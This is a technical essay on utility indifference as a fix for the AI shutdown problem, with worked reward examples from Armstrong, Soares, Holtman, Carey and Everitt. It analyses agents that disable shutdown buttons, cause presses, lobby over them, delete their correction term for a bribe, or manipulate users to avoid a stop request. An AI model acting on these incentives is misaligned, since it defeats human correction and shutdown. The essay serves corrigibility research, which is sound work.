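# Implementing utility indifference in trained and learned agents

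## Utility indifference and the parts of a trained agent

Utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent so that it expects the same value whether or not people shut it down or change it. At shutdown, the design credits the agent with the value it would have expected from carrying on, so the agent gains nothing by resisting or seeking shutdown. Stuart Armstrong set out the idea in 2010, and later authors have restated it for several kinds of agent.

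Most of that work concerns idealised agents with a written utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a number), a correct model of the world, and a procedure that picks the action with the highest average score. A neural network that has learned by trial and error has these only in part. Whether utility indifference carries over to such a network depends a good deal on which part of it has to be indifferent.

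### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button and has no reason to interfere with the button beforehand. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements. The agent's utility function must make it shut down once someone presses the button. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press, or an incentive to cause it. It must lead the agent to build only helpers and successors that also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should maximise its normal utility function.

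By default, an agent that maximises expected reward will interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if its operators shut it down first. The operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the robot can disable the button beforehand, which reduces its reward by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it is certain to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore disables the button, although survival is not part of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

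Soares and colleagues reject penalties for interference, even ones large enough to outweigh the gain from interfering (above 5 in this example). The robot still gains if the button stays unpressed, so it has reason to search for a way to keep it unpressed that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

A fixed reward at shutdown has a different defect. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up other reward to prevent the button press if the shutdown reward is too low, or to bring the press about if it is too high. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates an agent running a factory where a petrol car earns 2 until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards. The agent can divert some production into lobbying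 over when the press comes. Holtman varied what an electric car earns after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Of the seven values he tried, only 2 ended the lobbying.

Even if a designer found the right compensation for shutdown, it would not stay right for long. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose from shutdown than the compensation covers.

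Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach. Their robot is unsure what the human wants and treats a press of the switch as evidence of what that is. This gives the robot a positive reason to keep the switch working, provided the human is reasonably good at deciding when to press it.

### The formula

Utility indifference adds a correction to the agent's utility that changes with the agent's expectations. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI of unknown motives with explosives attached and a person ready to set them off. Normally such an AI would try to seize the detonator. Armstrong supposed that a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, triggers the explosives, and he grouped possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, he adjusted the utility of every world where the event happens by subtracting the average utility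 of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't. The expected utility is then the same whether or not the event happens, so the AI is indifferent between the two outcomes.

Soares and colleagues adapt this to a button and two utility functions: $U_N$ for normal operation and $U_S$, which favours shutting down. Their agent takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$ (which includes whether anyone has pressed the button), and takes a final action $a_2$. Its utility is

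$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

with the correction

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O\notin \text{Press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid O\in \text{Press};\,a_1].$$

The first term of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second term subtracts the utility it expects under $U_S$ after a press. Adding $f$ to the expected value of $U_S$ cancels the $U_S$ terms, so the agent expects $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O\notin \text{Press};\,a_1]$ whether or not the button is pressed, and the probability of a press does not affect this value. Because $f$ depends on $a_1$ but not on $a_2$, it does not change which final action is best after a press. The best action is still the one that scores highest under $U_S$, which is shutting down.

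In the robot's case, the expected normal utility is 10 and the shutdown utility is 0, so the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Disabling it is still worth 9, because the robot loses 1 unit of utility to prevent a shutdown that would no longer lower its utility.

Leaving the button alone is better than disabling it by exactly the utility lost in disabling it. Without that loss, both options would be worth 10 and the formula would give no reason to prefer either. Armstrong saw this and relied on the loss. He argued that an AI that does decide to defect will most likely leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler and less likely to fail. He also noticed that if the agent becomes certain that one outcome of the event cannot happen, the correction requires an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing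 zero by zero. He therefore wanted the event to be a quantum measurement, because nobody can push the probability of its outcomes to zero. A button that the robot can disable doesn't guarantee this.

Two faults remain even when every number is right. One is that the agent has no reason to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Suppose it can save a little effort by writing software for heavy machinery that ignores the shutdown button. Doing so lowers its expected $U_S$, but the subtracted term falls by the same amount, so the loss cancels and only the saved effort affects its choice. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* has a rule of thumb for this: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

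The other fault is that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts as though it never will be, which gives the agent a reason to arrange for a press when its luck is bad. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent values building an arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because it considers only the worlds where the button stays unpressed, and in all of those the coin came up heads. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this fault and regard the machinery problem as harder. Holtman later offered a construction that he proves meets all five requirements, though for an agent that is omniscient from the start and never has to learn.

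### How a trained agent learns

OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* describes reinforcement learning as teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state* (for example, the robot is at its workbench and the button works), takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. A *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards. When Holtman applies the shutdown problem to this setting, that sum serves as the utility function.

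The *value* of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s\right].$$

The *action-value*, or *Q-value*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ next and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. For the uncompensated robot, disabling the button has a Q-value of 9 and leaving it alone has a Q-value of 5. We can calculate these values because the example gives every probability, but a learning agent has to estimate its Q-values from experience.

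Some methods learn values and let the policy follow from them. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and takes the action with the highest one, so the value estimates *are* the policy. After each step it moves the old estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state $s'$. A close relative, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent in fact takes next, whether or not it is the best. This small difference separates off-policy from on-policy learning. In the wording of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, off-policy learning "learns the value of the optimal policy", while on-policy learning yields the value of the policy that the agent is carrying out, exploratory mistakes included. More generally, learning is off-policy whenever the policy under study differs from the one generating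 the behaviour.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy network directly. The agent runs through the task, and training makes the actions of good runs more probable and those of bad runs less so. A good run is one that beats a reference score, the *baseline*. For a network with parameters θ, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,(G_t-b)\right],$$

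where $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards and $b$ is the baseline. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can make it much less noisy.

Suppose the uncompensated robot begins by disabling the button half the time. Its average reward is 7, which is a natural baseline. Relative to that baseline, every run in which it disables the button scores 9 − 7 = +2. Runs in which it leaves the button alone score +3 when nobody presses it and −7 when somebody does, an average of −2. Training therefore pushes the robot towards disabling the button. If the trainer enters 10 instead of 0 for each run that ends in shutdown, the average reward becomes 9.5, runs that leave the button alone score +0.5, and runs that disable it score −0.5. Training now pushes the robot towards leaving the button alone, without the robot having to represent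 a button, a probability or a compensation.

The baseline often comes from a *critic*, a second network (or an extra output of the first) that learns to estimate values. The policy network, called the *actor* in this setup, selects actions, and the training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine whether those actions turned out better or worse than expected.

### What the formula needs, and what a network has

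The indifference formula requires an explicit utility function that a designer can add a term to, a readable and accurate estimate of expected value, and an agent that maximises the resulting sum. On the first requirement, Armstrong writes that the method works "if we have access to u and the ability to change it."

During training, the reward function is close to an explicit utility function. The reward comes from a program, or from another network that scores behaviour, and the developer controls it, so adding 10 to the reward of an interrupted run takes a line of code. After deployment, there may be no reward at all. The policy network then turns states into actions and nothing scores them, so there is no reward to correct, and crediting the robot with 10 would not affect the network.

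Value estimates are also used mainly in training. An actor can choose actions without its critic, so a developer can leave the critic out of the finished product. Even if the critic stays, it doesn't affect what a fixed actor does. Some methods for training language models have no critic at all. Q-learning agents are the exception, since they need their value estimates to choose actions.

A critic may be inaccurate, and then the compensation is too large or too small and some of the old incentives return. It may also accurately estimate the wrong quantity. The bonus term in the formula is the continuation value, the reward the agent would collect if nobody interrupted it, which is 10 for the robot. An ordinary on-policy critic is trained on what actually happens, including shutdowns. If the robot leaves the button alone and the reward includes no compensation, the robot finishes half the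 time and the critic correctly learns a value of 5 for that situation.

The theoretical papers mostly assume this difficulty away. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the agent knows the true model of the world. They add that if the agent's model differs from the truth, the calculations should use the agent's model. This makes sense for an agent that plans, since its expectations determine its actions. It also means that a designer needs to read the agent's own expectations, and a critic separate from the actor provides at best a proxy for them.

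The third requirement is the least secure. Training pushes a policy towards higher reward, but the resulting network need not calculate expected reward and pick the maximum. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the conditions behind a related argument, that agents will protect their own utility functions from change. One condition is that the agent has a model of the world and judges future scenarios by its current utility function. Agents that learn without such a model, including ordinary Q-learners and actor-critic systems, do not meet it. Such a network might disable a button without any calculation, because doing so was rewarded in training, or leave it alone for an equally shallow reason. In either case, the formula's guarantee does not apply directly, because it is a theorem about maximisers. People have to test a deployed network to find out what it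 pursues, if it pursues anything consistently.

### Three places where indifference could hold

In the original papers, the designer writes the utility function and the agent maximises it, so an indifferent function makes an indifferent agent. With a trained network, "the agent is indifferent" can refer to the training reward, the learning rule, or the network's preferences after training.

The training reward is indifferent if interrupted and uninterrupted runs receive the same reward on average, given what the agent did beforehand. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of indifference, which is of this kind, adds a corrective reward at the moment of change, equal to the difference between two estimates of future reward, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. In the robot's training log, this appears as a 10 where there would have been a 0. A developer can check this kind of indifference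 by reading the log, at least in a task simple enough that the true continuation value is known.

A developer can leave the reward alone, so that the log still shows a 0, and make the learning rule indifferent by arranging the update so that interruptions do not teach the agent to avoid them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in 2016 for interruptions that temporarily override an agent's actions. As Arbital explains their result, Q-learning already has this property because it values a state by the best action available there, regardless of the action the interruption imposed. Sarsa learns from the action actually taken, so it can come to avoid the states that precede interruptions unless someone modifies it. Everitt and colleagues classify the Q-learner's behaviour as "ignorance", since it acts as if it will always be free to act optimally, and report a proof that ignorance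 and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense.

The trained agent's own preferences are indifferent if the finished network, once in use, would give up nothing to make a shutdown more or less likely. Armstrong's argument about the detonator depends on this kind of indifference. Training logs don't show it, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. A test can let the agent affect the button by giving up something it values, and check whether it ever does so as the required sacrifice and what it otherwise stands to lose are varied.

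Either the reward or the learned behavior can be indifferent to shutdown without the other. A robot whose training never involved a button may show no interest in one, although its reward is 0 for a run cut short and 10 for a finished run. If a robot's trainers compensated every shutdown correctly, but the robot never tried the disabling action in training, it has received no correction for that action. The action would have earned 1 less reward, but the updates came only from runs in which the robot did something else.

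## Compensation computed from the agent's own value estimate

In the robot example, a person could enter a 10 in the training log for every interrupted run because the example stated what a finished run is worth. In most tasks nobody knows this number, and it changes as the run goes on. Stuart Armstrong's solution is to take it from the agent, since an agent that plans ahead must already estimate its future reward.

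### The corrective reward

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, considers an agent with reward $R_0$ and policy $\pi_0$ whose developers want to switch it to reward $R_1$ and policy $\pi_1$. To stop the agent from resisting or causing the switch, the developers give it a compensatory reward of $V(R_0\mid\pi_0)-V(R_1\mid\pi_1)$, where $V$ is the agent's own value estimate.

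Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this into a definition. A *history* $h$ is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. $W(\pi,R,h)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward it can expect according to $R$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from history $h$. When the developers change the reward and policy just after time $t$, this estimate jumps, and the *corrective reward* cancels the jump:

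$$C=W(\pi,R,h_{t+1})-W(\pi',R',h_{t+1}).$$

An agent whose value estimate falls from 10 to 3 receives 7, and one whose estimate rises from 3 to 10 loses 7. In a plain shutdown the new reward is always 0, so $C$ is the full continuation value, which is 10 for the robot. The formula also covers interruptions that change only the policy. For these, $C$ is zero in learners such as Q-learning, whose estimates do not depend on the policy they are following.

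For an agent that maximises expected reward, the two estimates become more specific:

$$C=V^*(R,h_{t+1})-V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1}).$$

$V^*(R,h)$ is the expected old reward under the best possible policy for $R$, and $V(R',\pi_A,h)$ is the expected new reward under the agent's own policy $\pi_A$. Armstrong and O'Rourke score complete histories, so both terms include reward for what the agent did before the switch. The agent therefore keeps the reward it earned under $R$ before the switch and gains nothing from earlier actions that score well under $R'$.

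Their example is a robot at a concert venue. It decides at the door who gets a wristband marked "18 and over", and later serves drinks at the bar. The door reward is −1 for asking to see someone's ID, and another −1 if the robot gets the wristband wrong and a human check finds the mistake. Humans check 1% of attendees. The bar reward is 1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without. Half of the attendees are old enough to drink, and judging this by a person's looks gives the right answer two times out of three.

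A robot that maximises the sum of both rewards gives everybody a wristband. This earns 0.99 per attendee on average, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. Suppose instead that the robot has the door reward at the door, then switches to the bar reward and receives the corrective reward $C$ at the switch. If it has given everybody a wristband, it expects 0.995 at the bar, and $C$ subtracts 0.995. After this correction, only the door reward affects which policy the robot prefers. That reward averages −1/200 for giving everybody a wristband and −1/300 for judging by appearance. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and at the bar it still serves whoever has one.

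Armstrong and O'Rourke call $R'+C$ a *pseudo-reward*. Two robots that have seen and done the same things receive the same ordinary reward, but they may receive different pseudo-rewards, because $C$ depends on what the agent expects and what it will do next. Suppose two door robots have identical logs, but one is going to serve drinks and the other is going to refuse every customer. $C$ subtracts the first robot's expected bar reward and subtracts nothing from the second. A trainer therefore cannot calculate $C$ from a record of events and has to query the agent, or a stand-in for it, during the run. An agent that can influence the estimate can also influence its own pseudo-reward.

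### Old reward before the switch, new reward after

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent maximising $R'+C$ acts optimally for the old reward $R$ up to the switch and optimally for the new reward $R'$ afterwards.

The second half is the easier one. Once the developers have paid $C$, nothing the agent does can change it, so only $R'$ is left to maximise. Before the switch, at some history $h_m$, the agent's expected total is

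$$V(R',\pi_A,h_m)+\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(R,h_{t+1})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1})\right],$$

where the averages run over the histories the agent might have reached by the time of the switch. The first term is the new reward the agent expects now. The third is the average of what it will expect at the switch. For an agent that reasons consistently these are the same number, since its present expectation already averages over everything it might learn in the meantime. They cancel, which leaves

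$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(R,h_{t+1})\right].$$

The agent maximises the value of following the current policy until the switch and the best policy for $R$ from then on. It therefore acts as an ordinary $R$-maximiser would if no switch were coming. It keeps investing in long projects under $R$, even when it knows the switch will come before they pay off.

In the theorem, the switch comes at a fixed time. The same reasoning extends to a button, provided that pressing it does not itself reduce the value the agent can get under $R$. At any history $h$ where somebody might press the button, the agent gets a total of $V^*(R,h)$ if it is pressed and can still collect $V^*(R,h)$ if it is not, so the value it can expect does not depend on the probability of a press.

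All of this assumes that the agent knows the true model of its world, and the proof relies on that assumption in three places. The first is the definition of $C$, where Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the agent's estimate $W$ with the true expected reward. The second is the cancellation, because the first term above is the agent's forecast and the third term is the amount the developers will actually subtract, so the two cancel only if the same model produces both. A false model would also work here, as long as the agent uses it too. The third is the conclusion that the agent's behaviour is optimal for $R$. If the shared model were false, the agent would still do what it believes is best for $R$, but it might be mistaken.

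In a trained agent with a separate critic, the cancellation is the step most likely to fail. Any difference between the critic's value estimates and the quantity the actor's behaviour tracks remains in the agent's total, giving the agent an incentive to seek or avoid the switch.

The two terms of $C$ also call for different kinds of critic. $V(R',\pi_A,h)$ is an on-policy value, so the agent's experience under the new reward will correct the estimate. $V^*(R,h)$ is the value of the best policy for a reward that the developers have just withdrawn. The agent will not follow that policy from this point, so no later experience in the same run can show whether the estimate was right.

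### Letting the agent keep a share of the new reward

$C$ cancels whatever new reward the agent expects after the switch, so before the switch the agent is indifferent to how well things go afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the arrangement is therefore unstable, since an agent that deleted $C$ would neither gain nor lose expected reward. The previous section described a related problem, in which an agent had no reason to build machinery that obeys the shutdown button.

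Their remedy is to subtract slightly less, using a small positive number $\epsilon$:

$$C_\epsilon=V^*(R,h_{t+1})-(1-\epsilon)\,V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1}).$$

Repeating the calculation above, the agent's expected total before the switch is now

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(R,h_{t+1})\right]+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1})\right].$$

The agent keeps a share $\epsilon$ of the new reward, so it now has a small reason to protect the arrangement if dismantling it would reduce the new reward the agent expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that for small $\epsilon$ the agent would "likely" still behave as the theorem describes.

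No positive value of $\epsilon$ is safe in every task, because the agent will give up old reward whenever the loss is smaller than $\epsilon$ times the gain in new reward. Suppose one action earns $\epsilon/2$ more of the old reward and another earns 1 more of the new reward. The first adds $\epsilon/2$ to the agent's total and the second adds $\epsilon$, so the agent takes the second, however small $\epsilon$ is.

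The concert robot example shows how small $\epsilon$ may have to be. Going by looks earns only 1/600 more door reward than giving everybody a wristband, while giving everybody a wristband earns 0.495 more bar reward. The robot therefore returns to giving everybody a wristband once $\epsilon$ is above 1/297, or about 0.0034, so even an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 is about three times too large. The agent never gives up more old reward than $\epsilon$ times the range of the new reward, but this bound doesn't prevent the failure, because giving everybody a wristband, including every teenager, loses only 1/600 of a point per attendee.

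A second problem appears when the agent can affect whether the switch happens. A press is now worth $V^*(R,h)+\epsilon V(R',\pi_A,h)$ to the agent, and no press is worth $V^*(R,h)$. If the new reward is worth 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the extra term adds 0.1 to the value of a press, so the agent gains by causing one. If the new reward is worth −10, the agent gains by preventing one. In a plain shutdown, where the new reward is always 0, $\epsilon$ has no effect, so it also gives the agent no reason to protect the arrangement.

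Holtman thinks the instability comes partly from how earlier authors modelled the agent. Soares and colleagues placed the reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman places it inside, so that his agent can change it, and has the agent judge any altered successor by its present reward function. His correction has the same form as Armstrong and O'Rourke's with $\epsilon$ at zero. In the simulated car factory, a successor without the correction would spend part of its output on lobbying over the button. That output is a loss under the present reward function, so the agent has some reason to keep the correction.

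The agent's reason to keep the correction is fairly weak. Holtman added a character that offers the agent extra petrol cars in return for deleting the correction. The agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6, and then lobbied for a later button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. He warns against relying on very large penalties because they would lead an agent to devote large amounts of resources to guarding its reward function against remote hazards such as meteorites. An attacker could also extract payment with even a not very credible threat to alter the function.

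### When to read the estimate

An estimate read at the start of a run goes out of date, as it did for the agent that won the lottery. Bad luck can leave the estimate too high. If the robot breaks half its parts and can earn only 4 by continuing, compensation of 10 gives it a reason to get itself shut down. The estimate therefore has to reflect everything that has happened up to the interruption.

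Armstrong and O'Rourke do this by calculating $C$ at $h_{t+1}$, just after the switch, and Holtman evaluates his two value functions in the state where somebody has just pressed the button. This also deals with the coin example from the previous section, in which the agent built an arm to press the button on tails, because the history at the moment of the press already includes tails. The compensation is therefore 0, and building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no more than watching the coin.

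If the value is read at the interruption, the agent still has a reason to avoid places where an interruption can happen. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is from the human's behaviour. In Carey's game, one option is worth either 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The other option is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the −50 outcome as +54, so it takes the first option whatever the human says. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game is not worth playing.

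Carey then adds a *button state*, a point on the way to the first option where the human can order a shutdown, and hard-codes the robot to obey that order. The human tells the robot to take the safe option and orders a shutdown if it ignores the instruction. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, so the game has an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can reach the same goal by a route that avoids the button state, the faulty robot takes that route and again causes a loss of 50.

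Giving a large fixed reward for shutdown does not help, because the working robots then shut down too and the human gets nothing. Carey next tries what he calls a very naive form of utility indifference, where the reward for shutting down equals what the robot would expect to receive once it has reached the button state. The shutdown works if a detour around the button state gives the robot slightly less reward than the direct route, because the robot then goes through the button state. If the detour gives slightly more, the robot takes it, and no instructions from the human can make the game worth playing. Carey considers a small gain from the detour just as realistic as a small loss, since a robot might find another use for the physical parts or computing power of its shutdown button.

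Holtman's simulations produce the same result for an agent with perfect knowledge. He let the factory agent press the button itself or disable it, and varied how either action affected car production in that one time step. When production fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed the same, it was indifferent between all three options. When production rose by 1%, it always pressed or disabled the button. The correction removes the agent's interest in what the button does, but not any separate gain from interfering with it. This makes the $\epsilon$ adjustment awkward, because even a tiny bonus for a press will lead a maximiser to press the button itself if it can do so without losing utility.

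Carey also considers compensating the robot for a shutdown with the reward it would have received by avoiding one. Suppose our robot can go to the workbench, where finishing its task gives a reward of 10 and the operators press the button half the time, or take a detour worth 10.1, where they cannot press it. With compensation of 10.1, the workbench is worth 0.5 × 10.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.05, so the robot still takes the detour. Compensation of 10.2 makes the two routes equal, but once the robot is at the workbench, a shutdown gives it 0.2 more than finishing the task, so it has a reason to cause one. No single amount of compensation makes the robot indifferent both when choosing the route and when at the workbench.

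Carey's own objection is that a robot kept exactly indifferent has no defined choice. Its designers could have it defer to the human whenever two options tie, but it would then defer in every button state, and giving it any autonomy would have little point.

### What an ordinary critic supplies

A critic trained in the usual way and read at the button state gives Carey's naive version at best. To begin with, it gives something worse. Without compensation, as the previous section explained, it values the bench at 5 rather than 10. If the trainer pays this 5 at each shutdown and trains the critic on the results, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, then 8.75, and so on. It settles where

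$$V=0.5\,V+0.5\times 10,$$

which gives $V=10$, the correct continuation value at the bench. This works only because some runs reach the bench and continue without a press.

A trainer who reads the critic one step later, after the press, loses that source of information. Every run that reaches this state ends in it, so the only reward the critic is trained on there is the compensation, which the trainer copied from the critic. Any value estimate is consistent with that data. Holtman can read his value functions in this state because his agent can simulate what would follow if it kept its normal reward. A critic learns only from outcomes that occurred in training, so the trainer needs to read it in the last state before the press.

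Even then, the estimate of 10 is the value of being at the bench once the robot has gone there, so it excludes the detour worth 10.1. To include the detour, the trainer would need its Q-value at the point where the robot chose its route. An on-policy state-value critic doesn't provide this, and a robot that has never tried the detour has no experience from which to estimate it.

### What the compensation guarantees

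Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what utility indifference guarantees the person in charge. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after being told to shut down.

They define a standard called *shutdown instructability*, which has three parts:

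- *Obedience* means that the agent, along with any subagents it has made, shuts down when the human asks.
- *Vigilance* means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value for them than shutting it down.
- *Caution* means that a shutdown would not leave the human with negative expected utility, so the agent cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

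An agent that meets the standard leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero. Utility indifference produces an agent that meets a weaker form of it, given a large enough penalty for failing to shut down when asked and four further conditions:

1. Whenever the agent's early behaviour is the best for its normal reward in the cases where no shutdown request comes, the human remains vigilant.
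2. After any such behaviour, the agent is still able to obey every request it will in fact receive.
3. Under every policy, there is some chance that the human asks for a shutdown and some chance that they don't.
4. Under every policy, a shutdown leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

The proof uses a theorem of Soares and colleagues. Under the third condition, the theorem implies that the compensated agent first does whatever is best for its normal reward in the cases where no request comes. The first condition then gives vigilance. The second makes obedience possible, and the penalty makes it the better choice. Caution needs no separate argument because it is the fourth condition.

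Most of the safety in this result therefore comes from its conditions. The compensation stops the agent from trying to influence the request for the sake of its effects. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption that this keeps the human vigilant. Another assumption is that the agent can still shut down afterwards, which is false if it has built machinery that ignores the button.

Carey and Everitt call the result weak because it covers obedience only in situations that arise under the agent's policy. Full obedience means that the agent would shut down even if somebody intervened and made a request that the human would never have made in that situation. Suppose a user enjoys the chatbot and never asks it to stop. A weakly instructable chatbot might ignore her if she changed her mind. They prove that full obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*: the human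 does at least as well as with a shutdown, even if what they want changes, provided they remain vigilant.

Jessica Taylor's variant, *causal indifference*, meets the full standard under weaker conditions, requiring only that some obedient policy exists. It scores a policy by adding its normal reward when an outside intervention prevents a shutdown request to its shutdown reward when an intervention causes one. The agent therefore has to prepare for both cases.

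Neither utility indifference nor causal indifference ensures vigilance by itself. In a counterexample from Carey and Everitt, the human wants a shutdown half the time and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them, in which case they may not ask. Manipulation also raises the agent's normal reward. The utility-indifferent agent obeys every request it receives but manipulates the human for the extra reward. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given 0. The causally indifferent agent chooses the same policy.

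## What errors in the compensation give the agent reason to do

All of these results assume that the compensation equals the continuation value. A critic's estimate of that value will usually be somewhat off, which gives the agent a reason to cause a button press if the compensation is too high, or to prevent one if it is too low. But interfering with the button usually loses the agent some reward, so a small error may do no harm.

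### How much error is harmless

Let $V$ be the continuation value and $e$ the *compensation error*, which is the compensation minus $V$. The trainer then credits $V+e$ at a press. If the agent leaves the button alone, a press comes with probability $p$. Preventing the press costs the agent $c$, and bringing it about costs $k$. The agent's options are worth:

- $p(V+e)+(1-p)V=V+pe$ for leaving the button alone
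- $V-c$ for preventing the press
- $V+e-k$ for bringing the press about

Preventing the press is better than leaving the button alone when $e$ is below $-c/p$. Bringing it about is better when $e$ is above $k/(1-p)$. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere as long as

$$-\frac{c}{p}\le e\le\frac{k}{1-p}.$$

This *tolerance band* follows arithmetically from the indifference formula. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related result about their $\epsilon$, a deliberate error. An agent has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a small enough deviation cannot make a worse policy the best one. Their argument shows that some harmless deviation exists, and the utility the agent would lose by interfering determines how large it can be.

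In the robot example, disabling the button lowers the value of a run by 1. Suppose that causing a press also lowers it by 1, and that the operators press the button half the time if the robot leaves it alone. Errors between −2 and 2 then give the robot no reason to do either. If the trainer enters 13 instead of 10 for an interrupted run, leaving the button alone is worth 11.5 and pressing it is worth 12, so the robot presses it. If the trainer enters 7, leaving the button alone is worth 8.5 and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot disables it.

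The band changes a great deal with the probability of a press:

| Probability of a press | Lowest harmless error | Highest harmless error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −100 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −1.11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | −1.01 | 100 |

When presses are rare, overcompensation is the greater danger. An undercompensated robot loses something only in the runs where somebody presses the button, whereas an overcompensated robot can gain the excess in every run by pressing the button itself. At $p=0.01$ this robot doesn't need compensation. With nothing credited at shutdown, the error is −10, but leaving the button alone is still worth 9.9, compared with 9 for disabling it, so compensation can only make the robot's behaviour worse, by being too large.

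However, $p$ is the probability at the time the agent chooses, and it can change during a run. An operator may press the button in only one run in a hundred, but a robot that sees the operator reaching for the button faces a probability close to 1. Compensation that is 5 too low was harmless a minute earlier, but now gives the robot a reason to block the operator's hand. If the agent can interfere at any time, only errors between $-c$ and $k$ are always harmless, which for this robot means between −1 and 1.

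An agent may also be able to make a press slightly more or less likely. If an action raises the probability of a press by 0.1 but loses 0.05 utility, the agent has reason to take it when the compensation is too high by more than 0.5. In general, if the compensation is off by $e$, the agent has reason to take an action that changes the probability by $\Delta p$ and loses $x$ utility when $e\,\Delta p > x$. The largest harmless error is therefore set by the action with the smallest utility loss per unit of probability changed, $x/|\Delta p|$. If the agent can change the probability without losing utility, any error can give it reason to do so.

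A larger $V$ makes it harder for a critic to stay within the limits, even though $V$ doesn't appear in them. An estimate that is 1% off is wrong by 0.1 on a task worth 10 and by 10 on a task worth 1,000, but what the agent loses by disabling a button need not grow with the task's value.

These limits apply to training as well as to planning. If the trainer credits $V+e$ at each press, runs that leave the button alone earn $V+pe$ on average, and policy-gradient updates favour whichever behaviour earns more. The difference is small near the edge of the band. With $e=1.9$ and $p=0.5$, leaving the button alone earns 10.95 and pressing it earns 10.9, a gap that chance could easily hide in a short training run.

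### Choice among routes magnifies the error

A critic that is right on average can still give the agent a reason to seek out presses, because the agent can choose routes where the critic overestimates the compensation. Suppose the robot can reach its goal by ten routes, each with a continuation value of 10 and a press probability of 0.5. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten errors is about 1.54 on average. Since the robot receives the compensation half the time, the route with the largest error has an expected reward about 0.77 above its true value. With a hundred routes, the excess is about 1.25.

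The robot will also give up real reward to get this excess compensation. A route worth 9.5 with excess compensation of 1.54 has an expected reward of 10.27, so the robot prefers it to an accurately compensated route worth 10.

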